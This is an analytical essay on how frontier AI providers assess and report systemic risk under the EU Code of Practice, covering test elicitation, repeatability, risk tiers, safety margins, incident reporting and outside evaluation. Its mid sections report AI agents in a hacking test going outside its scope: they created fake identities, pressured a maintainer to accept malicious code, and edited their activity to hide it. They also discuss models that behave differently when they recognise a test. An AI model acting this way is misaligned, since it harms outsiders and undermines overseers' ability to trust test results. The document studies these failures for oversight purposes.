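The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a small trial than the results support. Before releasing a model called Beam, its developer gave novices five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an extreme outlier. The developer nevertheless concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. A small, inconclusive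 study does not rule out a large effect, and because every participant had a model to work with, the trial could at best show a difference between the two models.

As long as models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, developers could argue that the models had little to teach a would-be attacker. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and took part in the laboratory trial, points out that models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so this argument no longer works. High scores show that a model can answer the questions, but establishing that it could lead to real harm requires separate evidence. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet it was among the models that produced no significant gain in the trial's main outcome.

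### Results that don't repeat

Testing a model only once on a prompt can hide a good deal of inconsistency. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four close variants. One prompt, for example, asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They included a family only if at least three out of four people had solved its original prompt. They ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models.

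The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer correctly on all 16 tries, four at each of the four prompts in a family. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

Mistakes cluster on particular prompts, so a model that is right 97% of the time gets through 16 tries without an error more often than the roughly 61% expected if mistakes fell at random. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right. Models with similar scores on single tries could also differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind on the stricter measure.

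The scores don't directly measure danger, because these prompts are harmless and the researchers deliberately chose ones that at least one model had failed. But a risk assessment still needs to distinguish occasional from consistent success. Someone who wants working malicious code can keep asking until the model produces it, so the relevant figure for that risk is how often a model succeeds at least once in several tries. The lowest-ranked of the 18 models was right 69% of the time on a single try, but got at least one of four tries right 84% of the time. A safeguard has to work every time, so the relevant figure for safeguards is how often the model succeeds on every try. Testers can repeat each test, vary the wording and report both figures. A provider that reports only the average for single tries may understate what a persistent attacker can get and overstate how dependable its safeguards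 are.

### Weak elicitation

Scores also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model's performance kept improving as AISI raised its budget to 100 million tokens, the largest the institute tried. The final score was therefore a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and a well-funded attacker might do better.

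The setting for reasoning effort can matter just as much. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% on their strict measure with almost no reasoning and 45% at high effort. The effect varied with the task. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its scores by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. A tester who chose low effort to save money would have badly underestimated some of the model's abilities while measuring others quite well.

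Refusals can also lower a score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs even on these harmless prompts, which lowered its strict score by more than four points. Refusals are likely to be more common in a test about pathogens or hacking. This is why the Code calls for giving testers a version of the model with few safeguards, and the time to read through its failures.

Testers can never be sure that they have reached a model's limit. The best practical check is to keep increasing the budget and improving the tools until the score levels off, and to report the set-up with the result. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the provider should assume that the model can do more. Even a score that has levelled off applies only to the tools the testers used because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a frontier model's capabilities depend partly on the software around it.

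### Results that go out of date

Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, according to METR, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. Later work suggests that the newer models would have given better help. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reanalysed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

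The team looked closely at the DNA task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for it, the original trial counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people completed the task. The success rate among those with a workable plan could have been as high as 41%, compared with 16% for the whole AI group. This figure may overstate how well novices in general would do with a workable plan, since people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

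Even so, the reanalysis weakens a reassuring reading of the trial, that a lack of practical skill would hold novices back however good the models became. Novices were held back partly by wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and cope much better with poorly written prompts. A new trial could find a larger effect, and until somebody runs one, the 2025 result is weak evidence about the models people use now.

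Hacking tests are ageing too. AISI expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models.

METR proposes running thorough trials at regular intervals, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, as the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The proposal also assumes that a developer can correct its mistakes. A company can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model if a trial shows it is more dangerous than expected, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

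The participants' 39 sessions alone took almost twice as long as the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most evaluations. A provider that waits until training is finished can't fit such a trial in before a normal launch. It would have to start with an early version of the model, or rely on a trial of an older model and allow for improvements since then.

### Models that recognise a test

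Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this can change how they behave. A model might perform below its ability or follow the rules more carefully than usual. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this as a possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's uplift results. A model might also behave worse than usual because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the second possibility by recreating an AISI hacking test in simulation. In the original test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people. In the recreated versions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar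 but weaker results in models from other companies.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly treats its surroundings as fake could do the same in deployment. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or recognition of the test. More realistic tests, access to the model's reasoning, and comparison of test results with the model's conduct after release can help to settle such questions, but none of them fully solves the problem. A clean result on a test of tendencies should therefore count for less than a bad one.

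### When a test does harm

The hacking test that Järviniemi and colleagues recreated took place in July 2026. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

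AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

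Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. That share, about a fifth, doesn't measure the model's general rate of misconduct. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some runs also contained a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going outside its limits. But agents also overstepped in some runs with the right instructions, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

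AISI had left the connection open, so the agents did not need to break out of their test environment. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. This had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

Other testers have made related mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which happened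 in January 2026 and was not discovered until August.

Both sets of incidents suggest that containment needs to work even when the model misbehaves and the staff make a mistake. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model acts as expected. It is building controls that restrict what agents can reach from its cyber ranges, and its evaluators will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route, and live monitoring that can block an action.

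These controls can make a test less accurate. The Code tells testers to match what a real attacker could do, and a real attacker has the whole internet, so an agent with a restricted connection may score too low. Testers can recover some of the realism by copying the tools and websites the agent needs into the closed environment, but the provider should still allow for a larger error in the result. Some loss of accuracy is better than putting people at risk who never agreed to take part. Appendix 3 offers little guidance on this trade-off, since it requires measures to keep the model secure during evaluations but has no specific rule about protecting outsiders from a model under test.

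## Estimating the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable

Test scores alone don't show how much harm a model could cause. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking problems, its provider still has to work out who might use that skill, what would stop them and how much damage they could do. The EU's Code of Practice divides this work into writing scenarios, modelling the risk and estimating it. The provider then compares the result with limits it has set.

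### From a scenario to an estimate

Under Measure 2.2, signatories write scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to attack a hospital, for every systemic risk they have identified. They decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, but both choices must be "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A single vague paragraph about criminals misusing the model would be unlikely to meet this standard.

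Measure 3.3 requires the provider to model the steps by which each scenario could lead to harm, using state-of-the-art methods and what it has learned from tests, past incidents and other sources. Many people call this threat modelling, but the Code's term is risk modelling because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Setting out the steps also helps testers decide where to look. For example, if criminals already find victims easily, an AI model that finds them faster adds little danger, so testers should concentrate on the steps where attacks usually fail.

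Measure 3.4 then requires providers to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. They can give ranges for the probability and for the damage in euros, but they can also comply without numbers, by using a single word such as "moderate" or "critical" or a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high".

Verbal estimates of risk are imprecise and open to dispute. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell from the labels that the risk has gone up, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how much further it could rise before the company would call it unacceptable. Outsiders may also dispute the label, as METR (2026) did when it found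 that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support a "very low" rating for the risk from automated research.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a provider worries that its new model could help criminals lock companies' data and demand money to release it. All the figures in this example are invented. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and each attempt has to get through four steps.

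| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a company with a usable weakness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Break into its network | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reach and lock the essential data unnoticed | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Get the company to pay | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without the model, the number of successes a year is:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3

The model doubles the second and third chances, which gives:

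1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 12

If each success does 5 million euros of damage, the nine extra successes add 45 million euros of harm a year. The provider has set its limit at 50 million, so the model passes.

But the provider can't know these chances exactly. Suppose its evidence suggests that, with the model's help, the third chance could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.4. At 0.12, criminals succeed 7.2 times a year on average and the added harm is 21 million euros. At 0.4, they succeed 24 times and the added harm is 105 million, more than twice the limit of 50 million. The central estimate of 0.2 is within the limit, but the added harm reaches 50 million when the chance is about 0.217, so the provider would exceed the limit if its estimate were too low by two percentage points.

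The chance for each step applies only to attempts that have passed the earlier steps. Criminals who break into a network are probably more skilled than average, so a test on randomly chosen volunteers could underestimate the chance for the third step.

The result also depends on what the provider leaves out. If the model makes extortion so easy that criminals make 1,500 attempts instead of 1,000, they succeed 18 times and the added harm rises to 75 million euros, even though the four chances stay the same. An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. Ninety-nine attacks costing 1 million euros each and one costing 401 million average 5 million, but a society may find one enormous loss much harder to absorb than a hundred moderate ones.

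### Capability tiers as a stand-in for risk

Measure 4.1 requires providers to define risk tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. They can add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or a risk estimate, but they don't have to set a limit in euros. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The provider's Framework must also outline the safeguards each tier would require. A provider can use a different kind of criterion only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk isn't one of the four compulsory ones.

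Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines such tiers with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of such experts.

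The main advantage of tiers is that a developer can test for a capability before release. In the extortion example, the provider also needs to know how many criminals will try, how often companies pay and how much each attack costs. It can't measure any of these in a laboratory, so a precise-looking total can rest on several guesses. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the second probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the range of added harm widens from 21–105 million euros to 12–135 million.

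The same capability can carry very different risks. If criminals made 10,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, the same model would add 450 million euros of harm while staying in the same tier. Tiers are also hard to combine. Measure 4.1 requires a judgement on the overall systemic risk as well as on each risk separately, and there is no obvious way to add a biology tier to a hacking tier. A provider can add up numerical estimates if they use the same unit. Critics can also challenge the specific assumptions behind those estimates, such as the assumption that a third of victims pay.

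The two approaches work best together. The provider in the extortion example could use its calculation to find the level of ability at which the added harm would reach 50 million euros, and set a tier safely below it. Testers would then only have to measure the ability, and the provider could explain why it set the tier there. Measure 4.1 pushes providers towards something like this by requiring them to justify how their tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable.

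Making tiers measurable is still difficult. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in advance, in much detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For the industry, it therefore recommends that developers give strong arguments that the risk is low. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. They could also reasonably disagree about terms such as "significantly help", for example about whether the modest help that AI gave novices in the 2025 laboratory trial was significant.

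### Allowing for error

Under Measure 4.1, the provider must apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty. The danger may grow, for instance if the model's abilities improve after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Safeguards may fail because users get round them or switch them off.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A simple rule would be to compare the limit with the upper end of the range instead of the central estimate, and the extortion model would then fail. If the upper estimate of the chance of success at the third step were always twice the central estimate, as it is here, a model would pass only if its central estimate were 0.108 or less. Criminals without any help already have a 0.1 chance at that step, so the rule would exclude almost any model that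 made it easier.

The provider could run better tests to narrow the range, or add safeguards. At the upper end of the range, a safeguard would have to remove about 61% of the model's help with the third step to reduce the added harm to 50 million euros. In practice it would have to remove more, to allow for the chance that it fails.

Providers can use the accuracy of earlier assessments, which the Code lists among the things to consider, to decide how wide to make their ranges. Outside forecasters' prediction of AI users' success rate in the 2025 laboratory trial was about five times too high, even though that question was much narrower than the chance of a catastrophe. Their error overstated the risk, but a company can't assume that its own errors will too.

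Some safety criteria don't depend on a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An AI company could adapt this by refusing to release a dangerous model if its safety depended on a single filter. This rule would work even if the company didn't know how often the filter failed, but it would help less if one trick could defeat several safeguards at once.

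If the risk is unacceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to deal with the risk before developing, releasing or using the model any further. The provider may have to hold the model back, restrict who can use it, or withdraw or recall it.

### Forecasting the next tier

Strong safeguards can take months to build, so a provider that waits until a model reaches a new tier may start too late. The Code requires each Framework to forecast when models will reach future tiers, and the main use of these forecasts is to help providers start in time. The provider can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It can also draw on surveys and on estimates made jointly with other providers.

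Suppose a provider estimates a 10% chance of passing the next tier within three months, a 50% chance within nine months and a 90% chance within eighteen, and that the necessary safeguard takes six months to build. If the provider waits three months to begin, there is a 50% chance that the model will pass the tier before the safeguard is ready at nine months. If it begins today, that chance is still between 10% and 50%. The provider therefore has to start work now and be prepared to hold the model back.

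Providers have some reason to forecast late dates, because an early date makes it harder to justify delaying expensive safeguards. Joint estimates could reduce the effect of one company's wishful thinking, but they could also give less weight to what the leading company knows from its unreleased models, which may be the best evidence available. The Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so an inaccurate forecast is not in itself a breach. The AI Office can still compare old forecasts with what happened and give less weight to those from a company that is repeatedly surprised by its own models.

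### Who sets the limit

Under the Code, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas in aviation and nuclear power a public authority does. The obvious objection is that the provider earns money from the release while other people suffer most of the harm. In the extortion example, the victims bear the 45 million euros of added damage, and a company that expects to earn far more than that from the model has a reason to set its limit at 50 million instead of 5 million. Better tests can help estimate the damage, but whether society should accept it is a question of values.

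Defenders of the Code can reply that criteria written in advance constrain the company that wrote them. A signatory must send its Framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If it later changes the criteria, it must record how and why, so it can't quietly loosen them for a model that gets a disappointing test result.

Anthropic's experience suggests that this constraint is real but limited. The company had pledged to stop training any model that crossed a set threshold if it wasn't sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge and adopted more flexible responses. The change came with version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

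People who follow Anthropic disagree about whether it broke its commitments. A personal post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe that the company did break its commitments. Even if it didn't, a voluntary limit lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. By contrast, a signatory to the Code that loosens its criteria must still justify to the AI Office how the new ones keep the risk acceptable.

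The company's reason for the change is harder to dismiss. It argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. This leads to what the company calls marginal risk analysis, which considers how much a company's models add to the danger other companies' models already pose.

The extortion example shows the problem with relying on marginal risk. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model, criminals are succeeding 12 times a year, and a second model may add almost no harm. Every later company could truthfully say the same, even though the technology as a whole has added 45 million euros of harm a year. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a risk report if marginal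 risk is a major reason for going ahead. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

A limit that applied to every company would deal with both the conflict of interest and the pressure from competitors. Anthropic had hoped its own thresholds would encourage something similar. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that if a model crossed a threshold, the company planned to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its current policy says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether their arguments are good enough. If governments take on this role, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence so that countries don't compete by weakening them. In the meantime, auditors and standards bodies could do some of the work voluntarily.

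Governments took a small step in this direction in 2024, when 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. But setting only a numerical limit would achieve little, because a provider could meet a limit of 50 million euros by choosing 0.2 instead of 0.22 for the third chance. Governments would also need rules for estimating the risk, including which end of a range to use and whether to count other companies' models as part of the starting point. A mistake in those rules would affect every company at once, and legislators may be slow to correct it.

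Even so, the better model seems to be nuclear power, where the regulator sets the limit and the operator has to prove that it complies. AI regulators could begin by setting limits in words for the worst harms, then add numbers as risk estimates improve.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, before any single model had clearly done so. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which could bring other dangers sooner than society can prepare for them. Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet it:

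- The company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
- The company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

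The policy compares the pace of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company would need to achieve that in one year to double the rate. An 18-fold gain would fall well short, and doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough either.

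*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in its filings for investors. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November, it published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, because of how fast its work was advancing overall and what it expected future models to do, and not because of anything it had seen in existing ones. The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

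Acting on expectation makes sense for this risk because, by the time benchmarks reveal a faster trend, the research behind it is already finished. Whether an observed threshold has been crossed can also depend on a very small difference. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just below the required two. With even a modest safety margin of the kind the Code requires, the company would have treated 1.97 as a reason to act.

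But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic doesn't say in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The company also prevented METR from publishing some of its forecasts, saying that confidential details could help other developers move faster. And it made the announcement in a document for investors, some of whom may see faster progress as good news.

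People also disagree about what counts as crossing such a line. On its forecasting page *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027*, FutureSearch asks whether Anthropic will formally declare that a model has crossed one of the company's next thresholds. It treats the November filing as a strong precursor that doesn't settle the question. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to distinguish ordinary AI development from AI that is truly improving itself, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

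Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic plans several precautions at this level, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and AI that searches those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans systematic checks of how its models behave, and internal attempts to break its safeguards that work better than those of the outsiders it pays to find flaws. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone. It promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model.

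The threshold therefore determines when the company should take precautions, but not how much risk is acceptable. A signatory to the Code must also decide that, because it can go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

### When assessment takes the place of action

A company can also use assessment to put off a decision. Asking for another study looks responsible and usually costs less than delaying a product, and a company can always find more to study. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026, Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, although it had no plans to release a more powerful internal model. Without a stated limit on acceptable risk, outsiders can't tell whether the higher rating should have led to a stronger response.

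The precautionary principle, in its common form, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. The Code mentions the principle only in a recital, but Measure 4.2 gives the idea more force by requiring a signatory to judge the risk acceptable before going ahead. An unfinished assessment should therefore delay the release, which gives the provider a reason to finish it.

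This works less well once a model is in use. Another round of study then does little to disrupt the company's business, because customers can keep using the model while staff investigate. A default rule, agreed in advance, would help. The provider in the extortion example could decide that only vetted customers may use the model for advanced hacking tasks as long as the top of its estimated range for added harm is above 50 million euros. The provider couldn't avoid this restriction by studying the risk further, but it would lift the restriction if better tests brought the top of the range below the limit.

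Precautions can also do harm, because security staff use the same skills as criminals to find weaknesses before an attack. If the model also helped them to prevent ten successful extortions a year, blocking everyone would avoid the 45 million euros of harm in the central estimate but lose 50 million euros of protection. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in its reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, whereas Measure 4.1 doesn't list benefits among the things a provider must consider. Limiting access to vetted users would preserve much of the protection as long as criminals couldn't easily pass the checks, so it is usually a better first precaution than a complete block.

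## Reporting the assessment and having outsiders check it

A provider that judges its model's risk acceptable must explain its reasons to the AI Office. The EU's Code of Practice sets out what the explanation must contain, who inside the company is responsible for the risk, and how quickly the company must report serious incidents. It also requires outside evaluators to test most new frontier models, but largely leaves companies to check whether they have followed their own Frameworks.

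### What goes into a Model Report

Commitment 7 of the Code, whose drafting Samwald and colleagues led, requires a signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The core of the report is a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margins. The signatory must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, if the justification relies on vetting users to stop criminals from using the model's hacking capabilities, one such condition would be evidence that criminals are passing the checks.

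The report must include all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, and explain how testers ran and scored each test and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. For each relevant test, the provider attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops the provider from showing only its best examples. The provider must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at its full ability, so the AI Office can see how much depends on the safeguards working.

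The report also describes how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work. The provider must report developments that change the risks more broadly, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. But it does not have to approve the report before the launch. If it considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may launch with an interim version and send the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version has to contain the reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider picture, but not the test results, so the AI Office may lack most of the evidence for about three weeks after a launch.

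### Who answers for the risk inside the company

Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities. The Code presumes that a large company complies if it divides them as follows:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring**, which includes carrying out risk assessments, goes to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
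- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

This arrangement separates the executive who wants to launch a model from the one who assesses it. But the Code does not give the risk officer a veto, so the protection depends on whether the board listens. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of such a culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

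The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, offers guidance on these rules. It interprets them through their wording, context and purpose, and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on how to divide the four responsibilities, which it considers most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. The guidance does not add binding rules. Using a checklist to confirm that a company has appointed a risk officer is also much easier than confirming that the officer can delay a profitable launch.

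### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadlines run from the day the provider learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Consequence | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
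| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider updates this report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. To encourage openness, the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

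The deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident, so they do little about incidents that nobody notices. A five-day deadline for the Claude break-in of January 2026, for example, would have started only in August, when Anthropic discovered the break-in. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news and social media, and to tell users how to report them.

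Providers don't have to file a separate incident report for a near miss. AISI's test in July 2026, in which a software maintainer refused a model's malicious code, could count as a near miss. But the provider may have to repeat its assessment and update the Model Report after a near miss, so the AI Office may still learn of it from the update.

### What the public sees

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary of a Model Report need only include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards.

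Some details are kept private for good reasons. A full description of how testers got past a biology filter, for example, would help others do the same. But readers of a summary may learn that a model passed its hacking tests without learning the tools or the budget, and outside researchers can't judge the result without those details. The public therefore relies mostly on evaluators who have seen more than the summary to provide independent scrutiny.

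### When outsiders must test the model

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a company to have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment, in addition to running its own tests. It allows two exceptions.

The first exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, and must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have reached the market before the Code came out in July 2025. An older model can thus serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it, provided there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.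 This exception is fairly safe at the frontier, because a model clearly more capable than the reference doesn't qualify.

The other exception applies when the provider can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting early, for example by holding a public call for 20 business days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could apply often. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that relatively few organisations are qualified to do the most demanding reviews, which take place inside companies.

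Evaluators need expertise in both the risk and model testing, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect any confidential information they see. To count as independent, they must not depend on the company for finances, operations or management, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. In return, they get the same kind of access as internal teams. The company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, which stops it from learning the questions and training the next model to answer them.

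Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing private data. It also normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Without these protections, a company could cut off the researchers who find the most serious problems.

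### Checking more than the score

Even if an outsider repeats a test and confirms the reported score, the company may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it or failed to apply the safeguards it promised. A reviewer needs the full argument and the evidence behind it to check the conclusion. Checking whether the company applied the safeguards requires access to its internal records, its staff and often its computer systems.

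METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report examined the reasoning and found two problems that repeating every benchmark in the report would not have revealed. Anthropic had used a survey of its staff as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected that the survey's small sample, broad questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

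These reviews also have limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. In another case, METR (2026) reviewed both an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's redactions for the public version. This kind of review is more useful to the public because it tests whether the published version gives a fair impression of the full one.

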